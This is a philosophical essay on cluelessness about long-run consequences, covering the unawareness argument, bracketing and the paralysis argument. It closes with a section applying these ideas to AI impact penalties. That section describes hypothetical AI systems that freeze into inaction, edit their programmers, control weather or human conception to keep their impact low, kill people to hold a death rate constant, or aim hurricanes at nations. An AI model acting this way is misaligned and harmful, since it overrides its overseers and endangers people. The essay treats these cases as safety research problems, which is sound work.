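Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem extends to every choice people make for the sake of the impartial good. DiGiovanni's argument, published in 2025 and restated in June 2026, relies on *unawareness*. People haven't thought of many possible consequences of their acts, and they understand others only in outline. Someone in 1750 deciding whether to invest in steam engines could not have assigned a probability to global warming, because nobody had the concept. Even a possibility people have thought of, such as "resources run out", includes many futures that differ enormously in value.

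The argument has three premises:

1. To be justified in preferring one act to another for its impartial consequences, you need grounds to "expect" that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act seems good by some rule of thumb.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such grounds. Any precise expected value would be arbitrary, and you shouldn't force yourself to make a best guess.
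3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. Other kinds of reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would still apply.

*Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited essays on this argument and offered up to $50,000 for one that changed the debate. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), which includes a strong objection to the first premise. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your credence in it ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can take a gamble that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take a gamble that saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain rescue on every probability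 in the range, so by the first premise you can't be justified in preferring either gamble to it. Yet on every probability, at least one of the gambles saves 50 or more people in expectation. Thornley thinks saving just the one person would plainly be wrong.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, wasn't convinced that it is a mistake to choose an act that isn't best under any of the probabilities. The example may also be compatible with DiGiovanni's premise, which is about particular pairs of acts. There is a strong case for choosing one of the gambles over the certain rescue, but no case for choosing either gamble in particular.

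Lewis answers the second premise by pointing out that good forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, even when the situation has no close precedent. Lewis infers that similar judgment about which acts do more good should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked such guesses against an act's total consequences, and that the possibilities people happen to think of may be a biased sample. Arepo, a commenter on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, argued that precise expected values work well in the short term and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. Even if that is so, a difference of degree can matter. Success at predicting next year's elections is weak evidence of an ability to predict whether a larger population will be good for people a thousand years from now.

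The obvious objection to the third premise is that the consequences nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation. This would turn unawareness back into simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should also change your beliefs about what else you have missed, which breaks the symmetry. Arepo responded that you should then update your estimate and carry on. But if some discoveries suggest that people have overlooked mostly harms and others suggest the reverse, it isn't clear which way to update.

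DiGiovanni seems to be right about bednets, where new considerations have already pointed both ways. It is harder to believe that *every* pair of acts is like this. A character in Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) describes a button that would certainly make humanity vanish, and thinks such cases make the most radical readings of the thesis implausible. But nobody has such a button, so DiGiovanni could restrict the third premise to choices people actually face.

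### Coin flips and matters of degree

The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges saw promise in the winning essays but did not award the $50,000 prize, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. The judges were hardly neutral, since DiGiovanni was one of them. The other two were Mogensen and Clifton, and Clifton has written about cluelessness with DiGiovanni.

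Thornley's other objection accepts all three premises and attacks the inference. In the case of the three rescues, you could flip a fair coin to choose between the gambles. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, flipping the coin has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[100(1-p)] = 50$$

lives on every probability in the range. It therefore beats the certain rescue of one person everywhere, and you are justified in preferring it. Someone could reply that the third premise applies to coin flips too, but then the example refutes the third premise, and the conclusion still fails.

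More generally, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, if an act isn't best on any function in the set, then some random mixture of the available acts is better on all of them. Thornley argued that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is such an act, because nobody could conclude just by thinking that $5 would do more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out, and Thornley conceded, that this shows only that $5 isn't *strictly* better than both, whereas the theorem requires something to be strictly better than $5 on every function. The original objection still shows that some impartial preferences are possible, but it is unclear how many real acts it excludes.

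Thornley recommends choosing an act that is better than all the others on at least one function in the set. One way to do this is to maximize expected value using the probabilities you would give if forced to name them, which is nearly what defenders of single credences advise. The rule also permits other choices. In the donation example, giving is uniquely best at *p* = 0.6 and keeping the money at *p* = 0.4, so both are permissible. Clifton regards being best on one function as very weak support for an act that may look terrible on others.

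Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, wants to replace maximality with a rule that allows degrees of preference. Under maximality, a clear preference can disappear if just one function ranks the acts differently. One of Vinding's formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. The donation has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 40, and keeping the money is worth exactly 0, so the score is 1/40 in favor of giving.

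Clifton's main worry is that nobody knows where the edges of such ranges are. In the example, if the highest reasonable probability of a good long-run effect were 0.69 instead of 0.7, the midpoint would be 0 and the preference would disappear. At 0.68, Vinding's formula would favor keeping the money. The formula avoids maximality's sudden changes, but when the foreseen benefit is small, a difference of one percentage point can change its verdict, as it can with a precise credence.

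### Bracketing

Many people's instinct is to ignore the effects they are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turn this instinct into a theory. They illustrate it with Mogensen's two charities, giving made-up values to the effects on three beneficiaries:

| Donation | Child the nets save | Child who gets the wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if resources last |
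|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, but anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 30 for the nets. If we set future people aside, the nets have a value of 10 and the wish has a value of 1. Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3, but then the wish would be at least as good for future people at every probability in the range, so there would be no cluelessness about them to set aside.

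In *bottom-up* bracketing, you consider each beneficiary separately, drop those for whom you can't tell which act is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. This can go badly wrong. Suppose you know nothing about whether the next card is red, and you have to choose between these two acts:

| Act | Ann, Ben and Cat, if red | Ann, Ben and Cat, if black |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
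| Second | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Whatever the card is, the first act produces a total of 11 and the second produces 20. But you can't tell which act is better for Ben, or which is better for Cat. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves only Ann, who is better off with the first act, so it recommends that act even though its total is certain to be worse.

*Top-down* bracketing avoids this mistake. You look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which you can tell which act is better overall. If the same act is better for each of these groups, you choose it. Here the largest such group is all three people, so you choose the second act. In the charity example it is the two children, so you choose the nets. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version because it never contradicts a clear judgment about which act is better for everyone taken together.

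*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), the other essay that shared second prize, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends the version they reject. On this view, reasons to help come from individual people, and only Ann clearly has a complaint. Mogensen was not entirely persuaded. Suppose we call whoever would get 20 from the second act "Twiggy". The first act is certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would get nothing from it. So whether anyone besides Ann has a complaint seems to depend on how we pick people out, and it is odd for a moral verdict to depend on that.

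Both versions can also rank options in a circle. A simple case is a choice between three acts that affect one present person and one future person:

| Act | Present person | Future person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | +100 or −100, with the chance of the good result anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 0 |

You can't tell whether B is better for the future person than A or C, because its expected value for that person ranges from −40 to 40. Bracketing therefore ranks B above A, and C above B, because each switch slightly benefits the present person. But you can compare A and C without any cluelessness, and A is better by 11 to 3. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time could trade A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of the A they started with.

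Kollin and colleagues give several replies. One is to read the rankings as claims about what to choose between two options rather than about which is better, since some philosophers hold that the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Another, for a choice among all three, is to exclude an act only if some other act beats it and also beats everything it beats. A, B and C all pass this test, while a slightly worse version of A fails it. A third reply extends bracketing to sequences of choices in a way that avoids the losing trades. These replies make the theory usable but reduce its appeal, which was that it seemed like simple common sense.

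The paper argues that bracketing favors helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future. This conclusion depends on which effects are uncertain. A commenter on the forum post *Bracketing Cluelessness* pointed out that the kind of catastrophe feared by people who worry about the far future might also kill bednet recipients soon, in which case a donor couldn't set aside only the far-future effects.

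Identity-affecting actions cause a deeper problem, because bracketing requires comparing two acts beneficiary by beneficiary. If a net saves a child, that child may have grandchildren who could not otherwise exist. If the child dies, the parents may have another, who would have different descendants. If never existing counts as zero welfare, each of these possible people whose life would be good is clearly better off under the act that could bring them into existence. Bottom-up bracketing doesn't set any of them aside, so the donor must compare two large groups of possible people without knowing which would have the better lives overall.

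Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of people. A donor could then be clueless about the whole 25th century and set it aside, regardless of who lives in it. But this gives up the idea that reasons to help come from individual people, which was the main argument for the bottom-up version.

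## Why weighing harms above benefits seems to require doing nothing

Greaves could set aside the effects of a three-second delay because a later harm and an equally likely benefit of the same size cancel out. Many people don't think harms and benefits balance like this. They think it is wrong to kill one person to save two, and that killing is worse than letting die. Philosophers call theories with such limits non-consequentialist. MacAskill and Mogensen think cluelessness is a bigger problem for supporters of these theories than for consequentialists. In their *paralysis argument*, published as a working paper in 2019 and a journal article in 2021, they conclude that non-consequentialists who take the long-run effects of their acts seriously should do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd, and that the usual non-consequentialist view must therefore be wrong somewhere.

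### Two asymmetries

The argument uses two principles. The first, the *Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. The second, the *harm-benefit asymmetry*, is that reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to benefit people by the same amount.

A case from the philosopher Philippa Foot shows why non-consequentialists seem to need both principles. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do it. The first principle explains why killing one person might be worse than letting five die. But Shelly Kagan pointed out that the driver would also be actively saving five people, so a full explanation has to compare doing harm with doing good.

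The argument would fail if doing good yourself counted for more than letting it happen, because the extra weight on benefits would then offset the extra weight on harms. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this idea with a case in which you can use a single vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. If benefits you produce yourself got the same extra weight as harms you do yourself, you would have more reason to save the one, which seems clearly wrong.

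### The Dice of Fortuna

Suppose two enchanted dice are sealed in a box. You don't know how many sides they have or what numbers are on them. If you shake the box and the total is below average, a life will be saved. If it is average or above, someone will be killed. You get $1 for shaking the box. MacAskill and Mogensen think it is clear that, on standard non-consequentialist views, you ought not to shake it, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing someone.

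The case needs a small correction. With two six-sided dice, the average total is 7. The chance of a total below 7 is 15 in 36, and the chance of 7 or more is 21 in 36, so even a consequentialist would refuse to roll. If a total of exactly 7 has no effect, killing and saving are equally likely. A consequentialist then rolls for the dollar, while someone who gives extra weight to killing still refuses.

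Going out for milk resembles rolling these dice many times. MacAskill and Mogensen cite estimates that an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in a thousand accidents are fatal. A hundred motorists who exist because of the trip will have about one fatal accident between them. The hundred who would have existed otherwise would also have had about one, so the trip causes some deaths and prevents roughly as many.

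### Scoring the trip

Suppose the trip brings a benefit of 1 and, in expectation, leads to 100 later harms and 100 later benefits, each of size 1. If harms that the driver does count double, the trip scores

$$1 + 100 - (2 \times 100) = -99$$

If the driver sits motionless at home, there will also be about 100 harms and 100 benefits. But the driver merely allows these, so harms and benefits count equally and the score is 100 − 100 = 0. Staying still therefore scores 99 more than the trip. A consequentialist, who gives every harm its ordinary weight, would score the trip at 1 and staying still at 0.

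More generally, if a harm done counts *w* times as much as an equal benefit, and there are *n* harms and *n* benefits, a trip with a foreseen benefit of *b* scores

$$b - (w-1)\,n$$

With 100 harms and a benefit of 1, the trip is better than staying at home only if *w* is below 1.01. A non-consequentialist would probably have to give harms more than double weight. If saving five people can't justify running over one, a harm done has to count for more than five times as much as an equal benefit, and even a weight of five gives the trip a value of −399.

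If harms weigh more than benefits, the unforeseeable effects of two options no longer cancel when the evidence about them is symmetric. Suppose again that helping an old lady across the road has a one in a million chance of leading to a dictator who kills ten million people, and that standing still has the same chance. A consequentialist subtracts ten expected lives from each option, and the two cancel. If deaths that the agent brings about count double, helping loses twenty and standing still loses ten. The agent then has a reason worth ten lives to leave the old lady where she is, even though the credences are equal.

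Having more ripples is also worse here than in the coin-tossing model, where the average net effect was zero however many effects there were. The average now falls by one for every additional pair of harm and benefit, so with 10,000 of each the trip scores −9,999, which is too low for any ordinary foreseeable benefit to offset.

### Whether distant harms count

Lenman would tell the driver to ignore invisible effects. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no sensible way to define these effects. They can't be all the effects that the agent doesn't know will follow, because then it would be fine to endanger strangers recklessly. They also can't be all the effects below some fixed probability. Suppose you are about to press a button because its chance of killing someone is just under the threshold, and then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. You would need to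 think again. A sensible threshold has to depend on how much is at stake, and the paralysis argument already includes the stakes.

This doesn't quite answer Lenman, who was worried about untraceable effects rather than merely improbable ones. Unruh (2020) gives a better answer in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*. The driver can't foresee who will die or when, but can foresee that there will be deaths. Similarly, someone who knows that a chemical will eventually poison a well has a strong reason not to pour it in, even without knowing whom it will hurt. The cases differ, though, because nobody expects the chemical to save as many people as it harms.

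A non-consequentialist might say instead that the driver isn't responsible for harms that other people choose to cause. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will do the killing, and will buy the weapons elsewhere if the trader refuses, yet the trader should refuse. So another person's choice doesn't always remove responsibility for the harm. It might still do so in the driver's case, because the trader knows what the weapons are for and the driver knows nothing comparable about the other motorists' children. But even then, many of the later deaths will be accidents that nobody chose, and this reply doesn't cover them.

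The length of the causal chain doesn't seem to matter in itself either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage magician's box full of millions of mysterious mechanisms. If you know that pressing the button will somehow leave a man in the front row dead, you kill him by pressing it. In *Chaos and Constraints*, Nye (2014) imagines that you can reach five drowning people by a road on which you will crush one person directly, or by a road on which you will crush four by setting off a contraption with hundreds of parts. It would be ridiculous to take the second road, killing three more people, because its causal chain is longer. Nye had already used chaos theory to argue that even a hermit who only tends a garden will cause disasters as well as prevent them, and that theories with constraints on harming therefore require people to waste away or kill themselves.

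MacAskill and Mogensen note that many non-consequentialists reject the view of harm behind the non-identity problem, on which the trip can't harm people who would not have existed without it. Even on that view, the trip can harm people who would have existed anyway, and a carton of milk is worth so little that a single expected death among them, counted double, would outweigh it.

### Whether staying still is also an action

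If the driver stays at home, the future will also depend on exactly what the driver did. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed that, roughly, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behavior that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Sitting still rules out nearly all of them, so on this account the driver seems to bring about the later harms either way. Staying still then scores 100 − 200 = −100, and the trip scores higher by exactly the value of the milk.

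MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on your sitting still even if no single event in it does. Suppose sitting still leads to three events, and every alternative leads to just two of the three. All three happen only if you sit still, but each would have happened under two thirds of the alternatives. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own account of conception, because someone born in 2150 in the driver's future would, unlike the three events, exist under almost none of the alternatives.

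Their other, stronger reply is that many philosophers reject Bennett's treatment of stillness because of cases like the following. Henry lies motionless in a sealed room, which lets dust settle and close an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Henry seems to have let Bill die rather than killed him. In a variation by Warren Quinn, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people, and it seems permissible for him to keep still, even though killing one person to save five usually isn't.

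But staying still doesn't always count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you lie there until they suffocate, you have done more than let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen say they don't know what makes this case different, so they aren't totally confident that their argument requires people to stay still. If it doesn't, they suspect it requires something nearly as bad, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan.

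### Counting only intended harms

The driver doesn't want anyone to crash. In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Richard Chappell discusses a suggestion by David O'Brien that non-consequentialists could use this fact. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that a harm you intend, or use as a means, is harder to justify than one you merely foresee. If only intended harms get extra weight, the 100 later harms count once each and the trip scores 1.

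But the driver on the narrow path doesn't intend to kill anyone either. That death is a side effect of reaching the five, and Chappell expects most non-consequentialists to want a principle that forbids causing it. Fiona Woollard argues in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist* that non-consequentialists should accept both doctrines, or replacements for them. Doing so would bring back the extra weight on harms done.

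Nye has a sharper objection to giving extra weight only to intended harms. Suppose you can save five people with failing organs either by cutting up one healthy person for transplants or by driving over four healthy people to fetch a drug. On this view, you may not kill the one, but you may kill the four because you would save five. Nye calls it narcissistic to kill three more people to avoid intending harm.

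Chappell suspects that intuitions about constraints depend mostly on how salient a harm is. People react strongly to a victim they can see or touch, and hardly at all to an unknown one in the distant future. This would explain why paralysis seems absurd while running over the person on the path seems monstrous. But salience is a poor reason to count one death more than another, so if it is the whole explanation, the constraint against running someone over is also hard to defend.

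One reader replied to Chappell that the paralysis argument sounds like a consequentialist's idea of how non-consequentialists reason. The objection has some force, because MacAskill and Mogensen follow the philosopher Seth Lazar in ranking outcomes by how strongly moral reasons favor them and then taking an expected value. Some non-consequentialists would refuse to combine constraints this way. They would still have to explain why it is wrong to roll the dice and fine to drive to the shop, and both judgments seem clear without any arithmetic.

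### Equal prospects for everyone

As far as the driver can tell, the trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so it makes nobody worse off in expectation, and the driver gets some milk. Philosophers call such an act *ex ante Pareto superior*, meaning that, judged beforehand, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Perhaps such an act is justifiable to everyone it might affect, including those it will in fact harm.

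MacAskill and Mogensen reject this using a case from Frances Kamm. A town is considering buying an ambulance with a computer that disables the brakes whenever stopping for a pedestrian would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, and the ambulance would save five patients for every pedestrian it killed. If each resident is equally likely to be any of these people, each gains a 5 in 10,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being run over. Everyone's prospects improve, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use the ambulance. They say this holds even if the law requires every vehicle to drive itself, so that the computer isn't replacing a human driver who would have had to brake.

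Unruh thinks this reply relies on the wrong prospects. Suppose a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge is likely to fall, and Ann swaps it for an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits a car, Ann has caused the crash. But the swap put no motorist in more danger than before, so it is very different from putting a rock on an empty rail. In another of Unruh's cases, an officer has to choose between two stores of vaccine with the same share of contaminated vials, and picks the one that involves less paperwork. The choice almost certainly changes who becomes ill, but it seems permissible.

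*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh's later article, explores the general principle that if an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The later harms of the trip then get no extra weight, so it scores 1 + 100 − 100 = 1 and beats staying still. In the thesis, Unruh accepts that people who do get hurt may have a claim to compensation, but it doesn't follow that the driver had a reason to stay at home.

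Unruh handles the ambulance case by considering each kind of harm separately and not letting benefits offset any of them. The ambulance increases everyone's risk of being in a road accident, and better care for patients doesn't offset that. The trip for milk is as likely to prevent a given future accident as to cause one, so it doesn't increase the risk of any kind of harm.

This seems to be the most promising reply, but its success depends largely on how finely one sorts the harms. Suppose the repaired Dice of Fortuna are as likely to drown someone as to save someone from drowning, and everyone is equally likely to be the person affected. Rolling them increases nobody's risk of drowning, so on Unruh's principle the reason against killing gets no extra weight, and $1 seems enough to justify the roll. Anyone who still thinks rolling is wrong will want to sort the harms more finely, for instance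 by treating being killed by the dice as a separate kind of harm. But then being killed by someone who exists because of the trip might be a separate kind too, and the trip does increase that risk.

Unruh's defense relies on the same symmetry of evidence as Greaves's reply to Lenman. The defense works for the timing of conceptions, where nobody has a reason to expect more harm from going out than from staying in, but it doesn't clearly work for bednets. A donor who has some reasons to expect a larger population and others to expect a smaller one can't rule out that the donation increases someone's risk.

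### Living for the long-run future

MacAskill and Mogensen avoid the conclusion that we should do nothing by accepting a very demanding duty. Their argument compares a small benefit now with enormous effects later, but some acts, such as working to prevent engineered pandemics, aim at the later effects. According to Southan's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, their response requires that large enough benefits can excuse harms, and that working to improve the long-run future is the only reliable way to produce such benefits.

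On Bostrom's estimate, one life is equivalent to a change of 10<sup>−16</sup> in the probability of extinction, so a sufficient gain doesn't have to be improbable. If a death counts twice as much as a life saved, an act that later causes 100 deaths and saves 100 lives needs a further benefit of 100 lives to break even. Lowering the chance of extinction by 10<sup>−14</sup> would provide it.

This permits little besides work on the long-run future. A trip to buy milk would be acceptable only if it helped somebody do that work. MacAskill and Mogensen write, "Your every motion must be at the service of posterity." They aren't very troubled by this, since they think consequentialism is just as demanding and have never seen much merit in rejecting a theory for asking too much. Non-consequentialists who value some freedom to live their own lives will probably mind more. Unruh thinks that people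 should help make the future better, but that any duty to do so is limited.

The way out is also doubtful even if its assumptions are granted. The reasoning that makes a driver responsible for later crashes also makes someone who prevents extinction responsible for every war and murder that follows. If harms done count double, the additional future has to contain more than twice as much benefit as harm to be worth bringing about. The case of the narrow path suggests a weight of more than five, which would require more than five times as much benefit as harm. Bostrom's estimate doesn't include this kind of weighting.

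Complex cluelessness makes the problem worse, because there are conflicting reasons to expect almost any large project to help or hurt in the long run. Suppose that, with harms already counted double, a project scores between −1,100 and 9,900, depending on which of several reasonable probability functions one uses. Staying still scores 0. Under maximality, the rule Mogensen applied to charities, someone may either work on the project or sit motionless at home.

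## The same problem for penalties on what an AI changes

In April 2019 Alex Turner, who devised the attainable utility measure, asked on the forum LessWrong why people were pessimistic about impact penalties (*best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*). Daniel Filan, then a graduate student working on AI safety, replied that any computer doing important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and so changes later weather. The computer also changes when people do things, because they wait for a program to finish or because the program redirects traffic, so they meet different people and "have different children".

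Turner asked how this fitted with an earlier claim that attainable utility works much the same however one describes the world. Victoria Krakovna didn't think the claim helped, because any reasonable description of the world distinguishes a future in which one person exists from one in which somebody else exists instead. Humans make this distinction too, but they can't foresee that taking another route to work will lead to a different child being born. Krakovna agreed with Filan that this was a major problem, and wrote in a separate answer that, taken literally, it means "there is no such thing as a low-impact action".

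A purely physical version of the argument is older. Armstrong and Levinstein had written that the fundamental challenge for their approach was that everything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles, and that the differences compound over time. Arbital's *Low impact*, a page in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI alignment, gives the example of a twitching thumb, which exerts a tiny force on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. The 2019 exchange seems to be the first time researchers on impact penalties applied the argument to who is born.

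Krakovna pointed out that if an agent can't perceive individual air molecules, all their arrangements look the same to it, as they do to us. (This has its own risks, since poisonous gas in a room can also be hard to perceive.) But a designer can't dismiss births as an irrelevant detail in the same way, because people are most of what the penalty is supposed to protect.

### How ripples swamp a penalty

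Suppose a designer measures only the number of road deaths over the next century. A machine can run an errand carefully, which foreseeably prevents one death, or recklessly, which foreseeably causes 50. Either way, it changes who is born, which adds or subtracts a random number of deaths. Suppose that number follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100.

Without ripples, the careful errand changes the number of deaths by 1 and the reckless errand changes it by 50. With ripples, the expected size of the actual difference is

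$$E|\mu + \varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2} + \mu\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

where *μ* is the size of the foreseeable change, *ε* is the ripple, *σ* is its standard deviation and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*. If the machine does nothing, the world it leaves behind is the baseline world, so the difference is exactly zero.

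| Act | Foreseeable change | Expected actual difference, *σ* = 100 | Expected actual difference, *σ* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful errand | 1 | 79.8 | 797.9 |
| Reckless errand | 50 | 89.6 | 798.9 |

The reckless errand's foreseeable change is fifty times as large as the careful errand's, but its expected actual difference is only 12% larger. If the two errands' ripple effects are independent, there is about a 46% chance that the careful errand would change the number of deaths by more than the reckless one. Both errands would receive a far larger penalty than doing nothing.

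Adjusting the weight on the penalty may not fix this. Suppose the careful errand earns 10 points of reward, and the reckless one earns 12 because it is faster. Without ripples, any weight between about 0.04 and 10 makes the machine run the errand carefully. With ripples of 100, the careful errand beats doing nothing only if the weight is below 0.125, and it beats the reckless one only if the weight is above 0.205, so no weight makes the machine choose it. If the designer starts with a high weight and lowers it, the machine does nothing until the weight reaches about 0.134, and then it runs the errand recklessly.

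Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worried that a designer who turns the weight down step by step might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. They also suspected that there might sometimes be no safe range, because the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. Changes in who is born would produce the same result even if nobody heard about the errand.

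Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. In an environment that is very sensitive to what the agent does, the agent either does nothing or, once the penalty's weight is low enough for it to act, may cause harm that the penalty doesn't distinguish from chaotic change. They think this matters most when the environment is sensitive to *typical* actions, such as moving around, which an agent needs for a wide range of tasks. If only firing a weapon had chaotic effects, an agent could still do most tasks under a penalty that stopped it from firing one. But conceptions are sensitive to delays of milliseconds, which almost any movement near other people can cause.

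Another option, which Amodei and colleagues mention, is to give the agent a limited budget of impact. In the example, a budget of 85 would allow the careful errand and rule out the reckless one. But the same budget would allow both if the standard deviation of the ripples were 93 instead of 100, and would rule out both if it were 107. The designer would have to know the size of the ripples to within about 7%, and nobody knows an errand's effects on the next century nearly that accurately.

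The vase and sushi experiments gave no sign of this problem, probably because a simulated robot on a small grid has no neighbors to delay. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, warns against assuming away the hard parts of the problem in simplified settings, and concludes that even defining low impact still raises many theoretical and practical issues. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them. An imitation tool can reveal that an agent is about to delete the wrong files, but it doesn't delay other people as a real action could.

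The problem might not appear until after testing. Arbital describes an AI that starts out with a simple picture of the world, in which most of its actions affect only a few things. An impact penalty seems to work because some plans seem to affect less than others. Later the AI becomes more capable and realizes that everything it does affects everything in its future. If the impact measure has an upper limit, every action now reaches it, so the penalty no longer affects which action the AI chooses, though it might make the AI choose none. Lindner and colleagues agree that better prediction strengthens the incentive to do nothing, but they don't recommend keeping agents ignorant, since an agent has to predict its side effects to avoid them.

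### Three ways to score the same errand

The road-death example makes it easy to compare impact penalties with moral theories, which neither Filan nor Krakovna did in their exchange. Suppose a fall in deaths counts as a gain and a rise as a loss. Averaged over all possible ripple effects, the careful errand has an expected gain of 40.4 lives and an expected loss of 39.4. The reckless errand has an expected gain of 19.8 and an expected loss of 69.8.

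A harm-averse ethic here gives losses double weight, and an impact penalty treats gains and losses alike as costs. Leaving aside the reward for the task and giving the penalty a weight of 1, the scores are:

| Way of scoring | Weight on gains | Weight on losses | Doing nothing | Careful errand | Reckless errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −50 |
| Harm-averse ethic | +1 | −2 | 0 | −38.4 | −119.8 |
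| Impact penalty | −1 | −1 | 0 | −79.8 | −89.6 |

The ripples cancel in an average only if the two weights add up to zero, which they do in the consequentialist's scores but not in the penalty. The designer of a penalty therefore can't use Greaves's reply to Lenman, however symmetric the evidence is.

Doing nothing scores best under both the harm-averse ethic and the impact penalty, which for the harm-averse ethic is the paralysis argument again. But the harm-averse ethic still scores the reckless errand much worse than the careful one. Even if the ripples were ten times as large, the gap would be 77 points, because this ethic gives losses and gains opposite signs. Under the impact penalty, the gap would be only 1 point. So someone with a harm-averse ethic who had to run the errand would still have a strong reason to be careful, while a machine with an impact penalty would have almost none.

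Combining all the deaths into one total makes the last two ways of scoring look better than they should. The trip for milk had 100 later harms and 100 later benefits, and a harm-averse ethic that counted each one separately scored it at −99. A penalty on each of those 200 changes, again with a weight of 1, would lower the score to −199.

Besides causing paralysis, the penalty can lead an AI to control a great deal in order to keep its impact low. A person who accepts the paralysis argument sits still, but a sufficiently capable machine could instead force the world back towards the baseline. In one example from Arbital, an AI sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather any further. In another, an AI edits its programmers to make sure they do what they would have done if it had stayed inactive. By the same logic, a machine might try to control when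 people conceive, so that its errands don't change which children they have.

### Chaotic weather and aimed hurricanes

A penalty has to count some enormous changes as harmless, but not all of them. Two cases show how hard this is. Filan had already adapted them from Arbital for a collection called *test cases for impact regularisation methods*. In both, an AI's job is to cool a data center.

In *Chaotic Weather*, an AI meant to cool a building can do nothing, cool it normally, or start an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Normal cooling will eventually change the position of nearly every air molecule on Earth, by as much as an ice age would. Filan wants the AI to cool the building normally, but a penalty based on individual molecules can't produce that result because it is the same for normal cooling as for an ice age. Filan suggests measuring regional averages instead. An ice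 age changes the average temperature of a continent, while normal cooling barely affects it.

A designer could try the same thing with births. The trip for milk may change who is alive in two hundred years, but there is little reason to expect it to change how many people are alive. A penalty on changes in population size would therefore not cover most of the trip's effects. It also would not penalize a massacre if enough extra births followed. In a similar case on Arbital, an AI that treats the world's death rate as a single quantity cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the rate where it was.

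*Chaotic Hurricanes* is a harder case because averages don't help. Whatever the AI does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, leaving the total about the same. If it cools the data center normally, the new hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. It could instead direct hurricanes at the industrial nations, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, making the data center easier to cool. A penalty on the number of hurricanes can't distinguish these two cases.

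There seem to be two ways to separate them. One is to measure where the storms land and how much damage they do, which requires some knowledge of what people value. Filan asked on AXRP in 2021 how a butterfly that changes the world's weather differs from a machine that deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city, except that we care about the second and not the first.

The other way is to detect that the machine aimed the storms. In the 2019 exchange, Filan was most hopeful about looking inside a system to see whether it was deliberately optimizing something it should leave alone, such as who will live in the long-term future. Filan thought this might take several philosophical advances, including a better account of what it means for a system to optimize something. A penalty based on what the agent expects would also treat aimed storms differently from accidental ones, because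 the agent can predict only the aimed ones.

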